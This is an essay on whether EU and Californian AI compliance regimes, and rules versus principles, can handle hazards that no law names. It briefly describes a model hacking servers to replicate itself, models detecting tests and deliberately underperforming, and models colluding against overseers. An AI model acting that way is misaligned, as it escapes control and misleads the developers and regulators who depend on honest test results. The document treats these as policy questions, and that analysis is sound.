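# Can compliance regimes deal with AI risks that no law names?

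## What it means for a law to name a risk

A compliance regime is a form of regulation in which a company fulfils its duty by meeting written requirements and documenting that it has done so. Product safety law in the European Union works this way. A toy maker builds to a set of requirements, tests the toy, signs a declaration and may then sell it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the same method to AI. For AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment or border control, the Act requires a conformity assessment, which *Article 3* defines as the process of demonstrating whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Companies can shorten this work by following a harmonised standard, which is a type of European technical standard. Once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, products that meet it are presumed to conform.

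California's *SB 53* (2025) takes a lighter approach. It requires the largest developers of advanced models to write, publish and follow a document describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Each developer supplies most of the content, and the state can penalise it for failing to publish the document, breaking its own commitments or making misleading statements about them.

Both forms require somebody to have thought of the danger before writing the requirement or test. This is a modest problem for toys and lifts but a serious one for AI, because each generation of models can do things the previous one could not.

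A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a bare electrical wire. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find the same pairing in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards. A hazard is named if a law, code or standard expressly identifies it, and unnamed otherwise.

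Frontier AI means general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Lawmakers have mostly defined these systems by the computing power used to train them, a rough stand-in for capability. California's statute covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and presumes that any model above it carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

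Some hazards of these models appear or grow as the models become more capable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, calls such hazards "capability-dependent". Biased answers are different, since a weak model can give them as easily as a strong one. A company can test a model thoroughly, correctly find no capability-dependent hazard, and then find one in the next model it builds by the same method.

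### Replication and deception

Two capability-driven hazards recur throughout the debate. The first is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other machines and keeps the copies running without human help. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a working replica needs copies of the model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its behaviour), the application code, and the software environment in which both run.

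*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download and which runs on consumer-grade hardware, received a single prompt. The model broke into a vulnerable server and installed a working copy of itself, which then attacked the next target. The chain ran across four machines on three continents, exploiting a different security hole at each step without human intervention. Because the model was instructed to do this and the targets were vulnerable, the experiment is evidence of what models can do, but it gives little information about what they are inclined to do or how far they would get against alert defenders. *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (ABC News, October 2026) reports a warning from the AI developer Anthropic that small models may be months away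 from replicating on small devices, and that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down".

Deception means that an AI system causes its developers or users to believe something false, for example about its abilities or actions. The glossary of the European Commission's chapter includes the case of a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. A developer might, for instance, test a model's hacking ability to decide whether it needs extra safeguards. If the model recognised the test and deliberately failed questions it could have solved, the developer would record a weak result and release the model without the safeguards. This hazard is especially awkward for a compliance regime, which relies on test results and documents, because the paperwork would be in order even though the test result was wrong.

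### Five situations

A hazard can stand in five different relations to the law, and a company's duties differ in each.

*A statute names it.* California's law lists, among its "critical safety incidents", a frontier model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A developer who discovers such an incident must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The entry excludes deception inside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion probably doesn't apply to the model in the hacking examination, since the examiners were testing for hacking skill. But the statute covers a named hazard only as far as its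 wording goes, and lawyers could dispute whether the model's poor marks demonstrate a materially increased risk.

Some risks are named only in a code or technical standard. One is collusion, in which two AI models cooperate against the wishes of the people in charge, even though one may have the job of checking the other. The Code of Practice lists "colluding" with other AI systems among the tendencies that its signatories must consider as possible sources of systemic risk, but the AI Act's definitions do not mention it. Replication has slightly higher legal status because Recital 110 of the Act refers to models "making copies of themselves". However, a recital explains the purpose of a law and imposes no duty of its own. A code can name a new hazard faster than most laws can. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked for regular reviews, such as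 every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, a schedule that few legislatures could keep. But the Code is voluntary, and a company that has not signed it can meet its obligations under the Act by other means.

*A text names it, but no valid test exists.* Autonomous replication was still in this position in October 2026, when *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) weighed two studies from the previous year. It concluded that the study by Pan and colleagues made the capability "weakly plausible" and the study by Black and colleagues made it "weakly implausible". Pan and colleagues had tested a few integrated scenarios, while Black and colleagues had tested a range of separate component tasks. Neither study had shown a model sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles such as acquiring resources and evading detection.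 The experiment with four machines goes further and leaves little doubt that a model can copy itself through a chain of break-ins. But it does not give a company a test that it can run on its next model and trust when the result is negative. The Code of Practice requires such a test, because its standard for rigorous evaluations includes "external validity", meaning that results can stand in for behaviour outside the test.

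*Only a general duty covers it.* According to a summary of the Code by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four specified risks and must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose hospital staff came to rely so heavily on improving models that they could no longer do the work themselves during an outage. The Code lists risks to critical sectors in general, but not loss of human skill. A signatory that thought of this hazard and judged that it met the definition of systemic risk would still have to assess it. The hazard would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, which is limited to help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of human control.

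The weakness of a general duty is that somebody has to decide what it covers. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act leaves much of this decision to developers, so "systemic risk" is a placeholder for what lawmakers did not know. This criticism is persuasive because a developer that looks for unlisted hazards and finds one creates more work for itself.

*Nobody has conceived of it.* No AI example is possible, because giving one would mean conceiving of the risk. An example from the history of chemicals is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. They were relatively inert and, by ordinary measures, less hazardous than the substances they replaced. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* recounts that the possibility of an ozone hole was unappreciated until 1974, when scientists first proposed a mechanism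 by which such chemicals could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. A conscientious regulator in 1960 could have tested CFCs for every listed harm and approved them.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The difference between CFCs in 1960 and replication today is the state of human knowledge. Economists have had terms for this since 1921, when Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction between roulette and matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead, about which "we simply do not know".

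The European Environment Agency adds a third condition, ignorance, to risk and uncertainty. Under risk, analysts know all the possible outcomes and can attach probabilities to them. Under uncertainty, they can describe the outcomes but have no adequate basis for the probabilities. Under ignorance, they don't know some of the possible outcomes. Stirling, in *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, similarly describes uncertainty as a problem with probabilities and ignorance as a problem with possibilities.

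People can easily mistake uncertainty for risk once someone has put a number on it. Stirling gives the example of nuclear power, where regulators' models suggested that a given reactor would have a large release of radioactivity less than once in 1,000,000 years. After one meltdown at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, the observed rate was more than once in 4,000 reactor-years. Four meltdowns at two sites are a small sample, but a difference of more than 250-fold is hard to attribute to bad luck.

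Not everyone accepts that unmeasurable uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. This view draws on an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, that a person whose choices do not fit a consistent set of probabilities will accept a series of attractive-looking bets that together guarantee a loss. The economist John Kay replies that sensible people decline most bets. Kay (2020) writes in the policy brief *Radical Uncertainty* that a pandemic was widely expected, yet it makes no sense to ask for the probability that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

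The dispute matters less to an AI regulator than it might seem. Friedman's formula covers only *conceivable* events. An official who insists on numbers can guess a probability for autonomous replication, and can even set aside a few per cent for "something else", but an engineer can't use that second figure to decide what to test.

People often call this last condition "radical uncertainty". *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for situations in which people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. Kay and King, who made the term popular, use it more broadly in their book *Radical Uncertainty*. They include cases where we do not know what kinds of things might happen, but they focus on the large range of events between those with calculable odds and those nobody could imagine. Their usage covers both replication and the undiscovered hazard, whereas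 the three-way scheme classes replication as uncertainty and the undiscovered hazard as ignorance. The three-way scheme is more useful here because a legislator can name replication but not the undiscovered hazard.

Carpenter and colleagues show what ignorance does to the mathematics of risk. A simple insurance model writes the total loss up to time *t* as

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Z is the loss from one event. An insurer who knows how often events occur and how losses are distributed can calculate a premium. But estimating the distribution of Z requires some idea of what could go wrong. For a new medicine that idea usually exists: doctors know what liver damage looks like, and the open question is how often this drug at this dose causes it. For frontier AI the list of events is itself incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues therefore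 sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has. They propose that teams write detailed scenarios to move events out of the unimagined group, and that insurance underwriters then estimate their likelihood and cost.

### How replication and deception acquired names

The European Environment Agency separates societal ignorance, where nobody has the relevant knowledge, from institutional ignorance, where the knowledge exists somewhere but does not reach the people who decide. CFCs before 1974 were a case of societal ignorance. Replication and deception at the start of 2023 were closer to institutional ignorance, because AI researchers had discussed both for years while the law addressed neither. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act almost two years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Carey describes how legislators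 added the category of systemic risk late in the process, in response to the new generation of models. Ziosi and colleagues note that most standards for managing AI risk also date from before frontier AI.

The AI Act of 2024 mentions self-replication in its preamble. In 2025 the Code of Practice listed self-replication and deception as possible causes of loss of control, and a few months later California put deceptive techniques into a statute. Within about three years, two hazards that no legislator had thought of have begun to appear in statutes. The law has gone further on deception than on self-replication, which still has no agreed test.

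Whether compliance regimes can deal with such hazards is now two questions. The first is whether naming a hazard is enough, since the name can come with narrow wording, a voluntary code or a test that nobody trusts. The second is what would deal with the next hazard, one now in the position of deception before 2023 or CFCs before 1974.

The remedy may depend on whether anyone already knows of the hazard. If some researcher does, the remedy is better communication between researchers and officials. If nobody does, the European Environment Agency recommends research, a diversity of technologies and attention to warning signs that are visible before the harm is. Its example is CFCs. Even without knowing about the ozone hole, people could have seen that CFCs were new, would last for a very long time and would spread around the whole planet, so any problem they caused would take many years to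 go away.

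## Whether rules or principles cope better with the unforeseen

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the authorities decide what it requires before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle, and a driver who has an accident may not learn exactly what the duty required until a court has considered the case. Legal scholars usually call such a principle a "standard".

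Principles seem well suited to hazards that no law names, though somebody still has to work out what they require of a particular model. A principle such as "keep your models safe" covers replication, deception and hazards nobody has foreseen, while a list of tests covers only what its drafters thought of. The main theories of rules and principles are largely about who works out the specific requirements, and when.

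Two US Supreme Court judges, Oliver Wendell Holmes and Benjamin Cardozo, disagreed about rules and principles in cases on a known hazard, driving across railway lines. Holmes thought the driver's duty was clear enough for a fixed rule. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) recounts that Cardozo replied with situations in which it would be unwise to stop and look, and preferred to ask in each case whether the driver had taken reasonable care.

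### What it costs to decide in advance

The best-known economic comparison is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes the two by whether the law's content is set before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a principle. In either case, somebody has to study the activity, its dangers and the possible precautions. The legislature or agency does this once for a rule, which makes rules more expensive to write. Principles are more expensive to apply, because each company pays lawyers and engineers to predict what a court will accept, and each court then has to settle the matter for itself.

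Suppose that a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody uses it, while a principle costs 10 to write and 10 per use. After *n* uses the costs are equal when

100 + n = 10 + 10n

which gives n = 10. For a single use the principle is much cheaper, at 20 against 101. For a thousand uses the rule costs 1,100 and the principle 10,010. Speed limits govern millions of journeys, so they repay the research behind them. Only a few companies build frontier models, which on this reckoning favours principles.

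Only uses before the rule goes out of date count. If developers change their methods so quickly that a rule is used only five times, it costs 105 over its life, compared with 60 for the principle, and the drafters then have to start again.

Kaplow treats timing and detail as separate questions. A rule can be crude or elaborate. Crude rules forbid some harmless conduct and permit some harmful conduct, and extra detail can reduce both errors. But drafters can add detail only for situations they can imagine.

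### When the first case is a catastrophe

The calculation so far assumes that society can recover from a mistake in the first case. When a court decides after a crash what speed would have been reasonable, it does little for the victim, but later drivers can learn from the ruling. After a catastrophe, such a ruling would come too late.

Principles affect conduct beforehand because companies try to predict how a court will rule, but companies may predict badly or have too little to lose. A company worth 1,000 that causes damage of 10,000 can pay for only a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

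Now suppose that a company that has to interpret the principle for itself has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it and causing a catastrophe, with damage of 10,000. The expected loss is 500, so using the principle once now costs 520. A rule that prescribes the right precaution prevents the damage and still costs 101. The rule would be worth writing for a single use even if the chance of misjudgement were only 1 per cent.

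This result depends on the rule covering the hazard. Let *q* be the probability that it does. If companies are just as careful about hazards outside the rule as they would be under the principle, the rule costs

101 + 500(1 − q)

which is less than 520 when q is above about 16 per cent. But companies may take less care over matters that no rule mentions. If their chance of causing the catastrophe then doubles to 10 per cent, q has to exceed 58 per cent.

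The figures are invented, but they show that the choice depends on who knows about the hazard. For a hazard that the drafters understand well, q is high and an early rule is the better choice. For a hazard that some researchers know about and the drafters do not, q is close to zero, and a principle is better because it gives the company a reason to listen to the researchers. For a hazard that nobody has conceived of, as with CFCs and the ozone layer before 1974, the company is as ignorant as the drafters, and the expected loss is the same under either system. The principle's only remaining advantage is that once somebody discovers the hazard, an official can act on it without waiting for the legislature to amend a list.

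### How vague requirements can give more certainty

In *Rules and principles*, the Australian scholar of regulation John Braithwaite (2002) argues that principles can give more certainty than rules where conduct is complex and changing, though he accepts that rules give more where it is simple and stable. He therefore rejects, for complex and changing conduct, the common objection that nobody can tell what principles demand.

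Some of the evidence comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad requirements, including that homes respect residents' dignity and provide a "homelike environment". Critics dismissed them as "motherhood statements". Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) report in *The Politics of Legalism* that they shared this view at the time and doubted that any two inspectors would apply the requirements the same way.

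They tested this by placing an experienced nurse in each home alongside the official team of two or three inspectors. The nurse and the team rated the home separately and were not allowed to discuss it. In a sample of about 50 homes, their ratings for "homelike environment" matched 88 per cent of the time. For a home's total score across all 31 requirements, the reliability coefficient was 0.93, where 1 is perfect consistency.

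American inspectors had far more precise requirements, and most checked compliance with over a thousand of them, but they agreed with each other much less. In one study, state and federal teams cited 437 lesser faults in 20 homes and agreed on only 8 per cent of them. In Tennessee, a second team cited just 25 per cent of the regulations that the first team had cited. The highest agreement, 58 per cent, was in a study in New York and Massachusetts.

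Braithwaite and Braithwaite, who with their colleagues observed about a hundred inspections in the two countries, attribute the difference to the number of requirements, since nobody can keep a thousand in mind. American inspectors formed a general impression of what was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite: "What will we call it? How about 1220 A?" In one home the dietary problems looked so serious that the team had no time to check them all. It marked every dietary requirement as met and sent for a dietician, who found many breaches two weeks later. Legislators had added detail to limit inspectors' discretion, but the longer list gave inspectors more regulations to choose from.

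The contrast between the countries is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The American percentages count only faults, whereas the Australian ones include agreement that a home had met a requirement. In the study with 8 per cent agreement, the two inspections were also about a month apart. Braithwaite and Braithwaite themselves thought inspectors from different Australian states would often disagree. But an experiment within the United States supports their explanation. Two-person teams in Wisconsin rated homes on just 11 criteria, with a reliability of 0.78. Their ratings had no significant correlation with the number of faults government inspectors had cited.

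It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. In Australia, 93 per cent of directors of nursing had attended a course on the requirements, so inspectors and managers shared an understanding of phrases that looked empty to outsiders. No comparable agreement exists on what makes a frontier model safe. Consistent judgments can also be wrong. Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare them to a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long and gives the same wrong answer every time. Similarly, two inspectors might agree that a model was harmless because it had deceived them both.

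*Making tax law more certain* (Braithwaite, 2003) proposes combining principles with rules. The legislature would write binding principles, including one against tax avoidance, and then perhaps a dozen sets of rules for the most common transactions. The rules would be worked examples of the principles, each with an explanation of its purpose. If a rule and a principle conflicted, the principle would take precedence. For AI, the principle might be that developers must keep their models under control, with a set of tests as examples. A developer whose model passed every test would still breach the principle if the developer had good reason to think the model was cheating.

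### Why principles need trust and attract guidance

Such a scheme needs officials who will enforce the principle against a company that has followed every example. Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, explains why this is difficult in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008). She describes seven paradoxes, in each of which principles can have both a desired effect and nearly the opposite one.

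A principle can communicate a regulation's purpose clearly to managers but be harder for lawyers to interpret. It leaves companies free to find new ways of complying, but companies that cannot tell what enforcers will accept often behave conservatively.

Regulators can become conservative too. Black observes that a principle, unlike a detailed rule, can make up for their lack of foresight. But they may settle into narrow interpretations, particularly when politicians give little support to tough enforcement. This is a serious weakness when hazards are unforeseen, because a principle might cover a new danger on paper while no official is willing to be the first to apply it.

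Principles give companies' compliance departments more scope, which helps strong departments and overloads weak ones. Black describes research suggesting that compliance is the least developed of financial institutions' internal controls. Principles can encourage an ethical culture, but they also require companies to prioritize compliance according to risk, which can hinder the growth of that culture.

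Black's last and ultimate paradox concerns trust. Companies have to aim for more than the minimum, and regulators have to state their goals clearly and enforce them predictably. Principles can help build this trust, but they work only where much of it already exists. Black adds that detailed rules do not necessarily avoid these problems.

Without trust, principles tend to turn back into rules. A company that fears punishment asks the regulator what would be enough to comply, and other companies then follow the answer. Appeals can also push regulators toward detailed rules. Black saw early signs that the tribunal hearing appeals against the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, would expect it to communicate precisely with firms even where no detailed provision existed. The Authority was publicly committed to principles, yet its handbook still ran to several thousand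 pages.

Black does not treat this as a simple failure, since principles need detailed rules beneath them in some areas, and rules need principles above them to stop companies from exploiting gaps. But guidance covers questions somebody has already asked, so as it accumulates, companies have less reason to look beyond it. The financial crisis did not settle the argument, because it gave principles "a severe battering" (Black, 2010, *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*) but detailed rules did not fare much better.

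### Who fills the gap, and when

Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Incomplete Law*, start from the premise that every law is incomplete. A complete law would specify all potentially harmful actions so clearly that nobody would need to interpret it. Real laws have either gaps or open boundaries. A rule that lists AI hazards has gaps, while a principle such as a duty to control "systemic risk" has open boundaries. Technological change makes both problems worse because it produces new cases that the old solutions do not fit.

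For Pistor and Xu, the important question is who holds residual lawmaking power, which is the power to interpret the law, adapt it and extend it to new cases. A court can use this power only when somebody brings a case, because starting cases itself would undermine its neutrality. A regulator, however, can monitor companies, open an investigation and stop an activity on its own initiative, before any harm has occurred.

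An official can also decide what a principle means for a particular model before its release, an option left out of the simple choice between fixing the law's content in advance and supplying it after the event. If this review costs 60 in the numerical example and catches half of the misjudgements, the cost of using the principle once falls from 520 to 330.

Pistor and Xu prefer regulators to courts when the law is highly incomplete, the activity could do substantial harm to others, and officials can standardise the actions that may cause the harm. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions. Standardisation is more doubtful, since nobody can list all the ways a model might do damage. However, officials can use existing computing-power thresholds to identify very large models, and they could examine each one, including for dangers that no law mentions.

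Acting early has drawbacks, as Pistor and Xu acknowledge in a companion paper, *Law Enforcement under Incomplete Law*. Regulators have to examine many harmless products to find a dangerous one, and they may block a useful one by mistake. *Incomplete Law* also assumes that legislatures, courts and regulators all pursue the public good. Pistor and Xu set aside regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator, because they consider it less fundamental than incompleteness. That assumption of good intentions may be too generous for AI, where a regulator has to recruit from or consult the few companies that employ most of the experts.

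### What rules do better

Principles give officials power, which is also a reason to prefer rules. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) considers the usual arguments for rules, based on certainty and predictability, often overstated, and defends rules largely as a way to allocate power. A rule keeps a decision with the people who wrote the rule. If an elected legislature has decided how much danger the public should bear, it may not want an inspector or a company to decide again.

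Rules also tell companies in advance what they can and cannot do, as Decker (2018) notes in a research paper for the UK government. A company can look up a rule, but it may breach a principle after an honest guess at what the principle requires. Black records the complaint that principles allow regulators to act retrospectively. This complaint is strongest when the hazard is new, because a developer facing punishment over a danger that nobody had described could reasonably ask what it should have done.

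Rules are also easier to enforce than principles. To prove that a developer missed California's deadline for reporting an incident, a prosecutor only has to compare dates. Proving that a developer's precautions were inadequate takes expert witnesses, and the developer will have experts of its own.

A general rule can also be harder to lobby against than a series of individual decisions. Pistor and Xu give the example of nineteenth-century American state legislatures, which incorporated companies one at a time by special bills. Allegations of corruption helped bring in general incorporation laws, but companies kept seeking special bills for the advantages they offered, until Delaware amended its constitution in 1897 to forbid them. A principle that officials apply separately to each of a few AI developers leaves similar room for lobbying. Each developer can bargain over what "safe" means for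 its own model, and it knows better than the officials what any precaution would cost.

Lobbyists can also influence rules while the legislature is drafting them, but those rules then bind competitors as well. Industry sometimes prefers specific requirements to vague ones. American nursing homes helped lead the campaign for more specific requirements because they thought broad ones led to unfair differences between homes.

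All these advantages depend on somebody having written the rule. A law that doesn't cover a hazard gives no notice of it and leaves prosecutors nothing to enforce. The case for rules is therefore strongest when the law names the hazard and there is a trusted test for it, and weaker when either is missing.

### Starting with principles for frontier AI

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this debate to frontier AI. They place requirements on a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules, such as one requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. The right point on the spectrum can differ between requirements and change over time, so they consider nine safety practices separately, including model evaluations, reporting and the protection of model weights.

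They advise governments to begin mainly with high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. Some requirements could be rules from the start, and the overall approach should probably become more rule-based later. Officials could learn which practices worked under the principles and then write those into rules.

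The advice rests on seven assumptions:

- A. Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change rapidly.
- B. Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- C. Developers are in the best position to invent better practices.
- D. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- E. Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- F. Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at setting detailed rules.
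- G. Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.

If these assumptions are wrong, Schuett and colleagues say, a heavier use of rules might be preferable.

The assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and the practices immature still look sound in 2026. For example, there is still no agreed test for autonomous replication. A detailed protocol written today would probably lock in a method that its inventors expect to replace.

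The assumption that developers can handle uncertainty is reasonable for the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and safety staff, but weaker for a small company whose model happens to cross a threshold. Black observes that uncertain firms become conservative. A cautious developer might delay a risky release, which would be welcome. But it might instead copy the tests everyone else uses because they are the easiest to defend, and then the principle would no longer encourage anyone to look for new hazards.

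Developers' incentives are a greater difficulty. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to improve safety but lack sufficient reason to do so. Together, these assumptions explain why close oversight is essential to the proposal. Without it, the company with the most to gain from a lenient interpretation of a principle gets to choose the interpretation.

Under California's *SB 53*, each developer writes its own commitments, so the state can do little about a commitment that is weak but faithfully kept. A developer that wants to avoid penalties therefore has a reason to promise less. Concern for its reputation may lead it to promise more, but relying on that is risky when customers have never heard of the hazard. The statute adopts the flexibility that Schuett and colleagues recommend, but not much of the supervision they call for.

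The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge a company's practices without knowing enough to write detailed rules. This is plausible for some tasks. An official who could not design a test for deception might still notice that a developer had run none, or had ignored a worrying result. But to catch a model that deliberately fails a test, the official would need access to the model, staff able to repeat the experiment and enough confidence to contradict the company's own researchers. Ford (2010), writing about securities regulation after the financial crisis, similarly argues that principles-based regulation requires regulators with enough staff, information and expertise to counterbalance industry.

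Building that capacity takes years, but governments can undo it quickly. Schuett and colleagues cite the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a sign that regulation was under way. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Such a change weakens a system of principles more than a system of rules, because a principle has little content until somebody applies it.

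A weak regulator would probably write detailed safety tests badly, but it could enforce simpler rules that require little knowledge of the hazard, such as deadlines for reporting incidents, duties to keep records of tests, and access to models for outside researchers. Management-based regulation goes further and requires a company to find its own risks, plan for them and follow the plan. Such rules can apply to a hazard before anyone has named it, and they produce the information a regulator would need to enforce a broader principle.

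Officials will also probably have to move from principles to rules more than once. They may learn enough about replication to write a sound test for it while the next generation of models brings a hazard that nobody has studied. They would then need both a rule for replication and a principle for the new hazard, along with staff who could tell when the hazard was understood well enough to write a rule for it.

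## What conformity assessment shows, and how a hazard gets onto the list

The EU's AI Act mixes principles with rules. It sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as adequate risk management and human oversight, and standards bodies write technical standards that turn them into specific procedures. A company that completes the process signs a declaration and puts a CE mark on its product, as a toy maker does. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the process in July 2026.

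### How a recruitment agent gets a CE mark

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that helps employers hire staff. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with little human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruitment agent that may compare CVs with job requirements, rank candidates, book interviews, draft rejection emails and conduct a first screening by chat.

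The company begins by stating the agent's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A provider is a company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The documents might describe an agent that shortlists candidates for office jobs and passes each shortlist to a human recruiter for review.

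The agent's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment, and recruitment is one of the listed uses. An exemption covers systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. An agent that only booked interviews might qualify, but one that ranks candidates probably would not, because it influences who gets the job. If the agent were not high-risk, the company could sell it without a conformity assessment.

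Next, Article 9 of the Act requires the company to manage the agent's risks. It must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the agent as intended. It must also evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, and any others that appear in data it collects after the sale. For this agent, unfair rejection of older applicants is a known risk. A manager might misuse the rankings to decide whom to dismiss. Complaints after the sale might show that the agent marks down people who took time off for an illness.

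The same article requires tests before the sale, against metrics and thresholds the company has set in advance. For example, the company might decide that the agent must shortlist equally qualified men and women at rates no more than two percentage points apart. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and for a recruitment agent the company makes that judgment itself. The duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

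Harmonised standards are supposed to explain how to do all this in detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting them at the European Commission's request, including standards on risk management, bias and cybersecurity. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform only with the requirements that the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but they then have to show for themselves that they meet the requirements.

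Nobody outside the company has to check the recruitment agent before it goes on sale. As Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), providers in seven of the eight areas use "internal control", meaning they assess themselves. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition. A biometrics provider that has not fully applied harmonised standards, or the specifications that can stand in for them, must generally go to a notified body, an independent assessor approved by national authorities. The notified body examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, which is its procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its products, and then keeps checking that the provider follows those procedures.

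According to the online guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, after the assessment the provider draws up a declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years, attaches the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database before selling it.

The company must assess the agent again if it makes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the company did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the agent's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Replacing the agent's underlying model with a more capable one could qualify, but it might not if the company had planned for the replacement in the original assessment.

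### The case against the certificate

A sceptic can argue from this procedure that a CE mark is worthless against new hazards:

1. A conformity assessment measures a system against written requirements.
2. The requirements reflect hazards that people knew about when they wrote them.
3. New capabilities create further hazards afterwards.
4. The certificate is therefore no evidence about those further hazards.

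By definition, an assessment measures a system against written requirements, but a written requirement can be to look for risks that nobody has written down, and Article 9 is partly a requirement of this kind. A risk can be reasonably foreseeable without appearing on any list. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, likewise reads the Act as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art.

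After the experiment with four machines, for example, a provider whose agent can run code and access its own model's weights could hardly call replication unforeseeable. It would therefore have to consider the risk, even though no requirement for high-risk systems mentions it. But if the recruitment agent reaches its model over the internet, it has no weights to copy, and the company could reasonably deal with replication in a sentence or two. Article 9 does not require providers to consider hazards that nobody could have foreseen.

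The sceptic has a stronger case on the standards. Nannini and colleagues report that security researchers have catalogued the main ways of attacking AI agents, but that the catalogues appeared too late for the drafting of the cybersecurity standard. The January 2026 working documents did not reflect them. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report by the think tank The Future Society, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

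A company that follows a standard gets the presumption of conformity, and then has little incentive to look for hazards the standard omits. In practice, the open-ended duty in Article 9 could shrink to whatever the risk management standard contains. That standard may be fairly broad. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is when they look for sources of risk.

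The rules for AI in physical products also support the sceptic. An AI safety component in a lift or a medical device counts as high-risk only if the law on that product already requires an outside assessment. Legislators wrote most of those laws before the AI Act and without AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues object that adding AI can make a product more dangerous without changing its legal category. They give the example of custom-made medical software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A mistake by such software could kill a patient, and medical device law puts the software in the highest risk class. But the same law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, so the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to the software.

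### When new capabilities arrive

The claim that new capabilities create hazards after certification needs qualifying, because a certificate applies to a particular system. If the new capabilities come with a new model, the change may count as a substantial modification, which would require the provider to repeat the assessment. The old certificate's failure to cover the new hazard would then matter less, since the provider could no longer rely on it.

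This protection has several gaps. A provider can avoid reassessment if it plans a change in advance and leaves the system's intended purpose the same. Users may discover that an unchanged system can do something its developer never tested. An agent's behaviour may also change gradually as it accumulates memories and responds to feedback, which makes it hard to say when the modification became substantial. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. On this reading, such an agent should not have a CE mark, which is a sensible result. But where the provider does the assessment, it has to reach that conclusion about its own product.

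Even in a reassessment, the provider measures the new version against the same requirements, and only its own search under Article 9 can reveal a new hazard.

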